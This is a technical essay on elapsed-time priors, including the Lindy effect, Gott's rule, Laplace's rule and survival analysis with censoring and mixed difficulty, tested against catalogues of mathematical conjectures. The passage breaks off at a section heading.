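# How long open problems take to be solved: empirical tests of elapsed-time priors

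## What elapsed-time priors predict and how waiting times are measured

An elapsed-time prior is a rule that forecasts how much longer something will take from little more than how long it has already taken. People use such rules when they know how old something is but not much about what will end it, as with the run of a play, a government's stay in office, or a mathematical conjecture that has not been proved. Under one rule, age makes no difference, so a problem that has been open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as it was in its first year. Under another, called the Lindy effect, the longer a problem has been open, the longer it is expected to stay open. Forecasters have applied both rules to scientific and technological goals, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Both rules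 can be checked against dated records of when mathematicians and engineers posed problems and when they solved them.

One long-open problem is Woodall's conjecture, a claim about directed graphs, which are networks whose links each run one way. Douglas Woodall posed it in 1976, and fifty years later it still has no accepted proof. How much longer should we expect to wait for one?

### If age makes no difference

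Three quantities are enough to state the rival answers. The resolution time of a problem, T, is the number of years from its posing to its solution. Disproving a conjecture counts as solving it. The survival curve, S(t), is the chance that T exceeds t or, in a long list of problems, the share still open at age t. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance per year that a problem still open at age t is solved. The hazard rate determines the survival curve, because S(t) is the exponential of minus the total hazard accumulated by age t.

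If the hazard rate is the same number λ at every age, the survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−λt).

The chance that a problem of age t stays open for another r years is S(t + r)/S(t) = exp(−λr), which does not depend on t. Statisticians therefore call the exponential distribution memoryless, and radioactive atoms are the standard example. The mean remaining wait is 1/λ whether the problem is new or five hundred years old. If the rate is 1% a year, Woodall's conjecture has a mean remaining wait of 100 years, an even chance of being solved within 69 years, and a 9.5% chance of being solved within the next ten.

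Under constant hazard, a problem's age adds no information about how much longer it will stay open once λ is known. The forecaster still has to get λ from a reference class, the set of past cases that provides the base rate.

### If the wait grows with age

The other answer is the Lindy effect, in which a thing's expected remaining life lengthens as it gets older. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who in 1982 took it from an anecdote, set in Lindy's delicatessen, about how long comedians' careers would last. Nassim Taleb later popularized the idea with the example that a book in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for forty more. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, describes things that follow this pattern as anti-aging. With an open problem, what lasts is the failure to solve it, so Lindy reasoning implies that the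 longer a problem has been open, the longer the expected remaining wait for a solution.

The loose form of the claim is only that the expected remaining wait rises with age, which happens whenever the hazard rate falls steadily. The strict form is that the expected remaining wait is proportional to age, which determines the shape of the survival curve. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) give the derivation, adapted from Eliazar, in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, a paper about how long signals from alien civilizations might last. If the mean remaining wait at age t is a·t, setting it equal to the mean implied by the survival curve and differentiating gives a hazard rate of (1 + 1/a)/t. This hazard rate produces a power law, with S(t) proportional to t^−(1+1/a). In the case Taleb describes, a is 1, so the hazard rate is 2/t and the share of problems still open falls as the inverse square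 of their age.

A forecaster could equally well assume that the median remaining wait matches the problem's current age, which gives the problem an even chance of staying open for that long again. This produces a different power law, in which the hazard rate is 1/t and the share of problems still open is inversely proportional to age. Ord points out that the two versions are incompatible, so people who use Lindy reasoning have to choose between them. For Woodall's conjecture, the mean version gives a mean remaining wait of 50 years and a median of about 21, while the median version gives a median of 50 years and an infinite mean.

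### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the median version differently. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he recounts visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoning that nothing was special about the timing of his visit. He therefore had a 50% chance of being there during the middle two quarters of the Wall's existence. At the start of that period, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end, one third as long. So he gave even odds that the Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. He published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is that one's own location, in both time and space, is probably not special.

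In general form, the chance that the remaining wait exceeds r, given that the wait so far is t, is

P(remaining wait > r | age t) = t/(t + r).

Setting r equal to t gives one half, so the median remaining wait equals the age. Under this prior, Woodall's conjecture has a 1 in 2 chance of staying open another 50 years, a 1 in 3 chance of staying open another century, and a 1 in 6 chance of being solved within ten years. Gott's 95% range runs from one thirty-ninth of the age to thirty-nine times the age, or from about 15 months to 1,950 years for Woodall's conjecture. The conjecture from 1526 has a 2% chance of being solved within ten years.

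The random-visit argument needs a prior distribution for the lifetime, as Caves (2000) points out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The argument describes where a random moment falls within a known lifetime, and without a prior this implies nothing about an unknown lifetime given the present age. Gott's result follows from a prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, which expresses near-total ignorance. When more is known about the lifetime, his rule can be badly wrong. Caves gives the example of an excited atom that has a known mean life of 20 minutes and has already lasted 15. Gott's rule gives it a one-in-five chance of lasting another hour, when the correct probability from physics is one in twenty. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) is blunter, declaring hostility to any attempt to extract precise probabilities from so little data.

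In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott concedes that a forecast from the recorded durations of similar cases can be tighter than one from age alone. His example is Bill Clinton's presidency. Clinton had been in office for 127 days when the *Nature* paper came out. Age alone put his remaining time between 3 and 4,953 days, while the record of earlier presidents put it between 72 and 4,295. He stayed in office another 2,795 days. Gott also refuses to apply the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. The same caution applies to a conjecture that somebody looks up because it has just made the news.

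Tests of this rule can succeed without supporting Lindy reasoning, as Gott's does. He reports that of 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared, 295 left office within his 95% limits and 17 did not, with one case undecided. But Ord shows that if you guess "as long again" for everyone in a population at every moment of their lives, half of the guesses are too long and half too short, whatever the shape of the survival curve. This holds even for human lifespans, where the risk of death rises steeply with age.

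A constant hazard also passes the test. Suppose people pose problems at a steady pace and solve each one at the same constant rate. For an open problem picked at a random date, the age and the remaining wait are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The chance that the remaining wait exceeds Y times the age is 1/(1 + Y), as in Gott's formula. A good hit rate across problems of mixed ages therefore cannot distinguish the two views. Distinguishing them requires sorting the problems by age and checking whether old ones are solved less often than young ones.

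### Laplace's rule, and a family that holds both answers

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a version of this question in the early nineteenth century. If an urn holds an unknown share of black balls and n draws with replacement have all come up white, his rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next ball is black. Laplace derived the rule by treating every possible share as equally likely at the outset and updating on the draws. If a year of work on a problem counts as one draw and a solution as a black ball, fifty years of failure leave a 1/52 chance of a solution in the next year and about a 16% chance in the next ten, nearly the same as Gott's one in six.

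Each white ball lowers the observer's estimate of the share of black balls, because it is evidence against the urns with many black ones, but the share itself never changes. A forecaster can therefore consistently believe that every problem has a constant hazard and still apply Lindy reasoning to a problem whose rate is unknown. Similarly, in a list of problems of mixed difficulty, the average hazard of those still open falls over time because the easy ones are solved first.

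Laplace's rule is a poor guide to young problems. It gives a conjecture an even chance of being solved in its first year if each trial lasts a year, but a 92% chance if each trial lasts a month, though nothing about the problem has changed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a model of when researchers might develop AGI, fixes this with two adjustable parameters. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success assigned to the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how slowly that chance falls as failures accumulate. In effect, the forecaster starts with Nv imaginary trials, v of them successes, and adds each real failure to the total. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is v/(Nv + n), or 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case where v = 1 and N = 2.

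In continuous time the hazard rate and survival curve are

λ(t) = 1/(N + t/v) and S(t) = (1 + t/(Nv))^−v.

This family includes both rival answers. If v is very large, t/v vanishes, the hazard stays at 1/N, and the survival curve becomes exponential. If v is 1 and the problem is much older than N years, the hazard is close to 1/t and Gott's rule follows. The mean version of Lindy reasoning corresponds to v = 2, again for ages far above N. For values of v in between, the median remaining wait rises with age along a straight line whose slope depends only on v. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, which applies the same curve to the length of strikes, proves that this is the only family with that property.

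The dispute is therefore about the value of v, and an empirical test of elapsed-time priors in effect estimates v. In the table, every problem starts at a rate of 1% a year (N = 100), and only v differs.

| v | Hazard rate at age 50 | Hazard rate at age 200 | Still open at 50 | Still open at 200 | Median further wait at 50 | Median further wait at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.33% | 67% | 33% | 150 years | 300 years |
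| 2 | 0.80% | 0.50% | 64% | 25% | 104 years | 166 years |
| 10 | 0.95% | 0.83% | 61% | 16% | 75 years | 86 years |
| Very large | 1.00% | 1.00% | 61% | 14% | 69 years | 69 years |

At age 50 the survival curves nearly coincide. With a list of a hundred problems, a share near 61% can be estimated only to within about five percentage points either way, so 50 years of records would hardly be enough to distinguish v = 1 from constant hazard. At age 200 the shares are 33% for v = 1 and 14% for constant hazard, and a hundred problems would be enough to distinguish them. Even then v = 10 and constant hazard would look alike, though that difference matters much less for a forecast. Problems that are old compared with N are the informative ones, but old problems with reliable dates are scarce.

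The family also cannot represent a hazard that rises with age, whatever positive value v takes. If problems get easier as they get older, because methods accumulate or more people work on them, a fit will push v toward infinity, which gives a constant hazard.

### Counting the problems that nobody has solved

These quantities are hard to estimate from real lists because some problems are still open, and we know only that their resolution times exceed their current ages. Statisticians call such records censored. The table below shows five invented problems as they stand in 2026, ordered by age at solution or, for open problems, by current age. The last two columns show the results of the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard method for handling censored records.

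| Problem | Posed | Solved | Age at solution, or in 2026 | Open just before that age | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1950 | 1960 | 10 | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | 1970 | 2000 | 30 | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| C | 1976 | open | 50 | 3 | 60% (no step) |
| D | 1920 | 2000 | 80 | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| E | 1876 | open | 150 | 1 | 30% (no step) |

The procedure goes through the ages at which problems were solved, from lowest to highest. At each age, it takes the problems that had reached that age unsolved, calculates the fraction that stayed open, and multiplies the running product by that fraction. Problem C counts as open at ages 10 and 30, then leaves the calculation at 50, when observation of it ends. The estimate therefore uses the fifty years it is known to have stayed open without ever counting it as solved.

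The three solved problems alone have a mean waiting time of (10 + 30 + 80)/3 = 40 years and a median of 30. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which includes the open problems, gives a median of 80 years. If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of solutions divided by the total years the five problems spent open, which is 3/320, or 0.94% a year. This implies a mean of 107 years. Leaving out the open problems therefore makes solving look more than twice as fast as it was.

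The error is larger when a list is younger. Suppose a large batch of problems was posed fifty years ago with a constant hazard of 1% a year, so the true mean time to solution is 100 years. The problems solved so far will have taken about 23 years on average. That average could not exceed 50 years under any hazard, because none of the problems has been open longer than that.

Kaplan-Meier assumes that the problems still open at the cut-off had the same prospects as others of their age. This fails if the list's compiler included famous open problems but left out dull ones. The estimate is also least reliable at high ages, where the evidence about v lies. The fall from 60% to 30% in the table rests on one solution among two remaining problems.

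To estimate v, a statistician calculates the probability of the whole record under each choice of N and v. A solved problem contributes the chance of staying open until the age at which it was solved, multiplied by the hazard rate at that age. An open problem contributes only the chance of staying open to its current age. For the five invented problems, the record is about 8% more probable under the best curve with v = 1 than under the best constant hazard. This difference is too small to be useful evidence, which suggests that a real test needs many more problems.

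The half-life from such a fit is a median, not a mean. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) applied Kaplan-Meier to conjectures from Wikipedia and fitted the result with an exponential curve whose half-life is 117 years. Under constant hazard, the mean is the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 169 years here. Treating 117 years as the mean would give a hazard rate of 0.85% a year instead of the 0.59% that the fit implies. Within the family above, the mean exists only if v is greater than 1. If v is 1 or less, a finite list of waiting times still has a finite average, but that average tends to keep growing as the list gets longer and older.

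## Theory: what makes a solving rate fall, stay level or rise with age

The hazard rate of a list of mixed difficulty can fall a long way with age even if no problem gets harder. Suppose mathematicians pose 200 problems in the same year. Half are easy, with a constant hazard of 5% a year, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.5%. At first the list has a hazard of 2.75% a year, the average of the two. Mathematicians solve the easy problems faster, so hard problems make up a growing share of those left, and after 50 years the list's hazard is about 0.9%.

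| Age | Easy problems open | Hard problems open | Hazard rate of the list | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.75% | 36 years |
| 10 | 61 | 95 | 2.25% | 52 years |
| 50 | 8 | 78 | 0.93% | 119 years |
| 100 | 1 | 61 | 0.55% | 136 years |
| 200 | 0 | 37 | 0.50% | 139 years |

The expected wait lengthens with age, as Lindy reasoning predicts, but only for about a century. By then nearly all the problems still open are hard, and the median further wait settles at 139 years. As Ord points out, the wait levels off whenever every rate in the mixture is above some positive minimum, so it can grow without limit only if some problems have rates arbitrarily close to zero.

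### Mixed difficulty

A well-known example of this effect comes from Proschan's study of air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airliners, *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000, reprinted from 1963). The pooled records suggested that a unit became less likely to fail the longer it had run. When Proschan analyzed each aircraft separately, the times between failures were exponentially distributed, and only the rate differed between aircraft. The University of Surrey's *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013) explains that he was worried because pooling the aircraft implicitly assumes that all the units are the same.

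Proschan could estimate the hazard of each unit in the fleet from its own record because each unit failed repeatedly. A conjecture is solved only once, so nobody can estimate its hazard in the same way.

Demographers have the same difficulty, because each person dies only once. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, built life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. They found that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors at each age are less frail on average than the original group.

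Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give the exact rule. At any age,

slope of the list's hazard = average slope of the individual hazards − variance of the individual hazards,

where the average and the variance cover only the problems still open. In the example above, the individual hazards are flat, so their average slope is zero. At the start each one lies 2.25 percentage points from the mean, which gives a variance of 0.0225², or about 0.0005. The hazard of the list therefore begins to fall by about 0.05 percentage points a year. The variance can never be negative, so mixed difficulty always pushes the list's hazard downward.

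The same work gives a second meaning to v, the number of virtual successes in Davidson's model. Suppose the hazard rates in a list follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers, with a mean of 1/N. If γ is the square of the ratio between their standard deviation and their mean, the survival curve of the list is

S(t) = (1 + γt/N)^(−1/γ).

This is Davidson's curve with v = 1/γ. The standard deviation of the rates equals their mean at v = 1, and falls to 71% of the mean at v = 2 and 32% at v = 10. Under constant hazard, all the problems have the same rate. An estimate of v from a list of conjectures may therefore measure how varied the list is, which depends partly on who compiled it. A compiler who keeps only problems of similar difficulty will produce a list with a high v, however much solving rates vary across mathematics as a whole.

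The shape of the curve apparently cannot show whether problems really get harder with age. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on mortality, proves that a hazard that falls smoothly enough can always be interpreted as selection among individuals whose own rates are constant. The condition is that the hazard falls, the fall slows down, and so on through every further derivative. All the falling hazards in Davidson's family meet this condition.

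### Forecasting when the difficulty is unknown

A forecaster who knew whether a problem was easy or hard could ignore the list's falling solving rate. Otherwise, the problem's age is evidence about its difficulty, just as the white balls drawn from Laplace's urn are evidence about its contents.

In the example, about 86 problems are open after 50 years, and 8 of them are easy. A problem picked at random from these has a 9.5% chance of being easy, down from 50% at the start. Its chance of being solved in the next year is therefore about 0.9%. A forecaster who stuck to the original 2.75% would expect more than two solutions a year from these 86 problems, when the true average is 0.8.

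Expert knowledge weakens the effect of age without removing it. Suppose an expert was 90% sure that a problem was easy when it was posed. After 50 years without a solution, the expert should be only 49% sure, and the estimated hazard should have fallen from about 4.6% a year to 2.7%. But this correction applies to a judgment made when the problem was posed. An expert who assesses the problem today presumably already knows that it has gone unsolved for 50 years, so a forecaster who lowered that estimate for age would count the same evidence twice.

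When the forecaster knows almost nothing, the result depends on how much weight they give to very low rates. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied this problem to explain why people discount delayed rewards as if the risk of losing them fell with the delay. Sozou treated the hazard as constant but unknown and gave it an exponential prior, as Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting*. If that prior has a mean of 1/N, averaging exp(−λt) over it gives N/(N + t), which is the curve with v = 1.

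Ord starts from a different prior, in which every rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely, and gets the same hazard at high ages, 1/t. The hazards match because both priors give a positive, finite density to rates near zero, and only those rates leave problems open for very long. If the density near zero is instead proportional to the rate, the hazard at high ages is 2/t, which is the mean version of Lindy reasoning. Much of the disagreement over v is therefore about how many nearly impossible problems there are.

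### Growing effort

We have assumed so far that the number of researchers working on each problem stays the same. If that number grows, the hazard per calendar year rises even when each researcher's chance of success in a year is fixed. With 2% growth a year, the number of researchers doubles every 35 years. A hazard that starts at 0.5% a year then reaches 1.4% after 50 years and 3.7% after 100.

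An effort clock, which counts researcher-years where a calendar counts years, makes this easier to handle. If effort grows at a rate g, the work done by age t equals

H(t) = (exp(gt) − 1)/g

years of work at the original level. At 2% growth, the first 50 calendar years contain 86 such years, and the next 50 contain 234. A problem with constant hazard per unit of effort is memoryless on the effort clock, but on the calendar its hazard rises exponentially. (Davidson's forecasts of AGI use clocks of this kind, based on researcher-years and on computing power.)

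Growth in effort shortens waiting times substantially. For a conjecture with a median wait of 117 years at constant effort, 2% annual growth in effort would cut the median to 60 years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies the same arithmetic to the number of actors who could each end a civilization, and finds that 1% annual growth in that number cuts the median survival time from 600 years to about 190.

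Growing effort raises the hazard over time, while mixed difficulty lowers it. If effort grows 2% a year in the example of 200 problems, the list's hazard falls from 2.75% to about 1.6% after 50 years, then rises to 3.7% after 100. It falls at first because the loss of the easy problems outweighs the added effort, and rises once they are gone because nothing then offsets the growth in effort.

With the right mixture, the two forces cancel exactly. Vaupel and Missov show that a level hazard has two simple explanations. One is that every member of the population has the same constant hazard. The other is that individual hazards grow exponentially, while gamma-distributed differences between the members pull the average down by just as much. Suppose the problems in a list start with an average hazard of 1% a year and v is one half, so that their rates vary widely. If effort grows 2% a year, the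 hazard of the list is

exp(0.02t)/(100 + 2H(t)) = 1% a year

at every age. The survival curve is a perfect exponential, though no problem in the list has a constant hazard per calendar year and the hazard per unit of effort falls steeply.

While effort keeps growing, the median further wait in this list is 69 years for a problem of any age. If the number of solvers stopped growing, the median would jump to 150 years and lengthen from then on. A forecaster who took the level curve as proof of constant hazard per unit of effort would not anticipate this.

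Comparing batches of problems from different periods might distinguish the two explanations, though studying a single batch cannot. In the example, a batch posed 35 years later has twice as many solvers from the start. Its hazard would begin at 2% a year, fall to 1.2% after 50 years and approach 1%. If every problem had the same constant hazard per calendar year, both batches would have the same flat hazard curve. The test assumes that the later problems are no harder on average, but mathematicians may well take up harder questions as their field advances.

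To account for growth in effort, Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, use the world's population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians and estimate that it has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1750. They conclude that this growth "essentially hides the true distribution" of solution times. They also suspect that the number of mathematicians has grown faster than the population. But the number of conjectures has grown at a similar pace, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may have grown slowly or not at all. Attention is also very uneven, so the total number of mathematicians is a poor guide to how many worked on a particular problem.

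### Partial results and abandoned problems

A problem's own hazard can rise with age without any new researchers, because partial results accumulate. Suppose a proof needs three steps in a fixed order, and mathematicians complete each step at a rate of 3% a year. The mean time to a full proof is 100 years, but an early solution is very unlikely. For an observer who knows only the problem's age, the hazard is 0.1% a year at age 10, 0.9% at age 50 and 1.6% at age 100, and it approaches 3%. Someone who knows that two of the steps are complete would put the hazard at 3% at any age, so knowing how much progress has been made is much more useful than knowing the problem's age.

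Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, warn engineers that a mixed list can hide gains of this kind. In one of their examples, 70% of the items have a failure rate that rises with age, and the other 30% have a low constant rate. The pooled rate starts to fall when about half the items with rising rates are still working. They find the same reversal even when the rising rates grow exponentially. Their condition for a reversal is the rule given above, applied to two groups: the pooled rate falls when the variance of the individual rates is greater than their average slope.

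Ord gives a version of this result for an unknown hazard. If every problem's hazard rises in proportion to its age, but the scale of the hazard is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the hazard of the list eventually falls as 2/t. Lindy reasoning then works for the list even though every problem on it is getting easier. Lindy reasoning stops working at high ages if the individual hazards grow exponentially, as they would if effort grew by a steady percentage each year.

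Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, compare this with the search for oil. The effort needed to find a given amount of oil had risen over the preceding century. Geologists may have steadily improved over that time, but they had probably found the largest and most accessible fields first. Mathematicians could likewise be improving while their success rate on the remaining old conjectures falls.

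Vaupel and Yashin also plot a population in which 95% of the members have a steadily rising hazard and 5% have zero hazard. The hazard of the whole population rises and then falls, as the zero-hazard members come to make up most of those left. A list of conjectures would show this pattern if partial results made most of them easier but a few were impossible to solve. Davidson's family cannot reproduce the early rise.

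Researchers may also lose interest in a problem. If a conjecture starts with a hazard of 2% a year and the number of people working on it shrinks by 2% a year, its total hazard over all time is 1, which gives it a 37% chance of staying open forever. If it is still open after 19 years, it will more likely than not never be solved. This effect is stronger than the one in ordinary Lindy reasoning, where the wait grows but a solution eventually comes.

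Neglect looks much like mixed difficulty when time is measured in calendar years, since both make the hazard of a list fall. They differ when time is measured in researcher-years. A neglected problem's hazard per researcher-year stays the same, but the problem receives fewer researcher-years per calendar year. If people return to it, perhaps because of a new method, its hazard per calendar year recovers in full. A century of hard work without a solution is much better evidence of difficulty than a century of neglect. Two conjectures of the same age can therefore deserve quite different forecasts, but an elapsed-time prior based on dates alone gives them the same one.

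### How much data a test needs

Even if effort were constant, a test would have to distinguish curves that lie close together over most of the record. The table compares constant hazard with the v = 1 curve, both with a median of 117 years, the half-life that AI Impacts found for conjectures. The last column gives the number of problems a test would need if mathematicians had posed them all at once and tracked each one to the age in that row. With that many problems, if v is 1, the record would typically be about 20 times as probable under the best-fitting v = 1 curve as under the best-fitting constant hazard.

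| Age | Still open, constant hazard | Still open, v = 1 | Median further wait, constant hazard | Median further wait, v = 1 | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 70% | 117 years | 167 years | 1,900 |
| 100 | 55% | 54% | 117 years | 217 years | 410 |
| 200 | 31% | 37% | 117 years | 317 years | 120 |
| 350 | 13% | 25% | 117 years | 467 years | 50 |

For more than a century, the shares of problems still open differ by at most a few percentage points. The curve for v = 1 drops faster at first because its hazard starts at 0.85% a year, against 0.59% for the other model. The two hazards are equal at about 52 years, and the curves meet at the median. The gap becomes large only after that, and by age 350 the share still open is twice as high for v = 1 as for the other model.

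For a problem about 50 years old, like Woodall's conjecture, the choice of model hardly affects a short-range forecast. The chance of a solution within ten years is 5.8% under constant hazard and 5.6% under v = 1. For a 200-year-old problem, the chances are 5.8% and 3.1%, and the median further waits are 117 and 317 years. The forecasts differ most for the oldest problems, which are also the rarest.

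Real lists are less informative than the table suggests, because their problems have different ages and most are young. If the number of conjectures posed each year grows by 2% annually, half of all conjectures ever posed are less than 35 years old, and fewer than 2% are more than 200 years old. A complete list of this kind would need nearly 600 conjectures to provide the same 20-to-1 evidence. With 144 conjectures, the typical result would favor the true curve by a factor of only about two.

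Hisano and Sornette studied 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved. They simulated catalogues from an exponential distribution and from three alternatives, including a lognormal, whose hazard eventually falls. The differences in fit were not significant, and they chose the exponential, with a rate of 1% a year, because it was the simplest. With so few conjectures, one would expect roughly the same result whether v was 1 or very large, so their failure to reject a constant hazard is weak evidence for it.

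A larger data set does not settle the question if it has few observations at the extremes. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) gives an example from tests of AI agents, where task length takes the place of a problem's age and the hazard is the agent's chance of failing as it works. Ord had earlier found that a constant hazard fitted the data reasonably well. Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter lets the hazard rise or fall, and found a falling hazard for every AI model in the data. A log-logistic curve, which also has two parameters, fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The Weibull estimate of the task length that an agent would complete 99% of the time is one-twentieth of the log-logistic estimate, and Ord concludes that the data cannot show which curve is right.

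## Catalogues of famous conjectures

Three studies have used lists of well-known conjectures to estimate how long such problems stay open. The first two also forecast when someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

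### Eighteen solved problems

Arbesman and Courtland published the first forecast in *New Scientist* in December 2010. By Hisano and Sornette's account, Arbesman and Courtland collected the resolution times of 18 solved problems, estimated the share solved by each age, and gave P versus NP about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Steve Cook introduced the problem in a paper on 4 May 1971, so it turned 53 in 2024. The forecast therefore seems to imply that about half of the 18 problems were solved within 53 years.

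A reader soon objected on the magazine's website that the method included only solved problems. Leaving out open problems makes solving look much faster than it is, as the invented examples earlier showed.

The forecast also appears to leave out the 39 years that P versus NP had already been open. If half of all problems are solved within 53 years and the hazard rate is constant, that rate is 1.3% a year. A problem still open at the end of 2010 would then have about a 17% chance of being solved in the next 14 years, not the 50% chance that a newly posed problem has over its first 53 years.

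Bolton made a more general objection in a reply that *New Scientist* published in February 2011. Past waiting times are a guide to future ones only if the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time. But there are now many more mathematicians, and they have computers, the internet and more earlier results to build on. If these changes have made solving faster, past waiting times overstate future ones, and the forecast was too pessimistic in this respect. Omitting open problems made it too optimistic, however, and the 18 resolution times don't show which error is larger.

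Hisano and Sornette's larger catalogue gives Bolton some support. They found that the number of conjectures posed grew by about 2% a year between 1850 and 2000, while the number solved grew by about 3.5%. If the hazard were constant and posing grew steadily, the two rates would eventually match. Taken at face value, the gap means solutions per open conjecture rose by roughly 1.5% a year, close to the 1.8% growth they report for the world's population. But Wikipedia's editors may have been more likely to list a conjecture if someone had solved it recently, which would produce the same gap.

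### The Wikipedia catalogue

In *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (*The Mathematical Intelligencer*, 2013), Hisano and Sornette wanted a list that included open problems, so they took about 160 conjectures from Wikipedia's list. They looked for the original source of each conjecture and of any solution, and dropped 16 conjectures whose dates they could not establish. This left the 144 described above, of which 60 were solved and 84 were open in January 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to show that the list is representative.

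Their most useful result is about how growth in posing distorts the record of solved conjectures. Suppose mathematicians pose conjectures at a rate r·exp(as), where s is the date, today is s = 0, and a is the growth rate, here 2% a year. Let f(t) be the density of the true resolution times. A conjecture that takes t years can appear in today's list of solved ones only if somebody posed it at least t years ago. Adding up all the posing dates that qualify gives the number of solved conjectures with resolution time t:

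n(t) = f(t) × ∫ r·exp(as) ds, from s = −∞ to s = −t,

which equals

n(t) = (r/a) · exp(−at) · f(t).

The factor exp(−at) appears because mathematicians posed fewer conjectures in the past. With 2% annual growth, the rate 200 years ago was 1/55 of today's, so solutions that took 200 years must be rare now even if many of today's conjectures will take that long.

The number of solved conjectures that took longer than t years is therefore at most (r/a)·exp(−at)·S(t), where S(t) is the true survival curve. Since S(t) cannot exceed 1, this number must fall at least as fast as exp(−0.02t) whatever the true distribution is, even if it is a power law.

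The table shows how much this can hide by comparing a constant hazard of 1% a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette chose, with the v = 1 curve whose median is 117 years. In both cases, the number of conjectures posed each year grows by 2% a year.

| Resolution time longer than | All conjectures, constant hazard | All conjectures, v = 1 | Solved conjectures, constant hazard | Solved conjectures, v = 1 |
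|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 82% | 85% | 55% | 52% |
| 50 years | 61% | 70% | 22% | 20% |
| 100 years | 37% | 54% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 200 years | 14% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The two models' true shares at 200 years differ by a factor of nearly three, but the models predict almost the same pattern among solved cases. Out of 60 solved conjectures, both predict that about three took more than a century. An exponential pattern in solved cases is therefore weak evidence against Lindy reasoning, because growth in the rate at which conjectures are posed would produce a similar pattern even if Lindy reasoning were correct.

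With a constant hazard of 1% per year, the solved conjectures would have a median resolution time of 23 years. The median for Arbesman and Courtland's 18 problems was apparently near 53 years, probably because they chose problems that were famous for staying unsolved for a long time.

### A test borrowed from the theory of recurring events

Hisano and Sornette also compared the ages of open conjectures with the resolution times of solved ones. They used the Palm-Khinchin relation, a theorem about recurring events, such as trains arriving at a station. Suppose the gaps between trains have survival curve S(t) and mean m, and an observer arrives at a random moment. The time since the last train then has density S(t)/m, which matches the density of the gaps only if they are exponentially distributed.

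In their version, resolution times correspond to the gaps between trains, and the ages of open conjectures correspond to the times since the last train. After they removed all times under 20 years, the two curves coincided except for the four largest values. They concluded that the underlying distribution was close to exponential at high ages.

The theorem does not fit conjectures well. It assumes a stationary process, but the study found that the rate at which conjectures are posed grows by 2% a year. It also assumes that waits follow one another, as with trains, where each arrival starts the wait for the next. A proof does not cause anyone to pose the next conjecture, and dozens of conjectures are open at the same time.

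The comparison can be justified in another way. The number of open conjectures of age t is r·exp(−at)·S(t). Dividing the number of solved conjectures by this gives

solved with resolution time t / open at age t = λ(t)/a,

where λ(t) is the hazard rate. The growth factor cancels. If the two curves have the same shape, the ratio is the same at every age, and so is the hazard. Hisano and Sornette's test is therefore a reasonable one for a complete list, even though the theorem they cite does not apply.

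The test is probably too weak to distinguish the two hypotheses. If v = 1, with a median of 117 years, the two curves never differ by more than about eight percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap that large with the 42 solved and 80 open conjectures that Hisano and Sornette used in their simulations.

The list is also far from complete. The counts of 42 and 80 apparently exclude conjectures removed by the 20-year cut, which would have been 18 solved and only 4 open. If the number of conjectures posed each year grew by 2% annually and the hazard was 1% a year, a list of 144 should contain about 43 open conjectures less than 20 years old. Presumably a recent conjecture seldom gets onto Wikipedia's list unless someone solves it. Because so many young open conjectures are missing, the ratio of 18 to 4 would imply a hazard of 9% a year in the first 20 years and about 1% after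 that, which could be mistaken for strong support for Lindy reasoning.

Hisano and Sornette noticed that, before the cut, the curve for open conjectures lay above the exponential ceiling, which should be impossible in a complete list. They inferred that many conjectures with intermediate waiting times were missing.

### Four curves that fit about equally well

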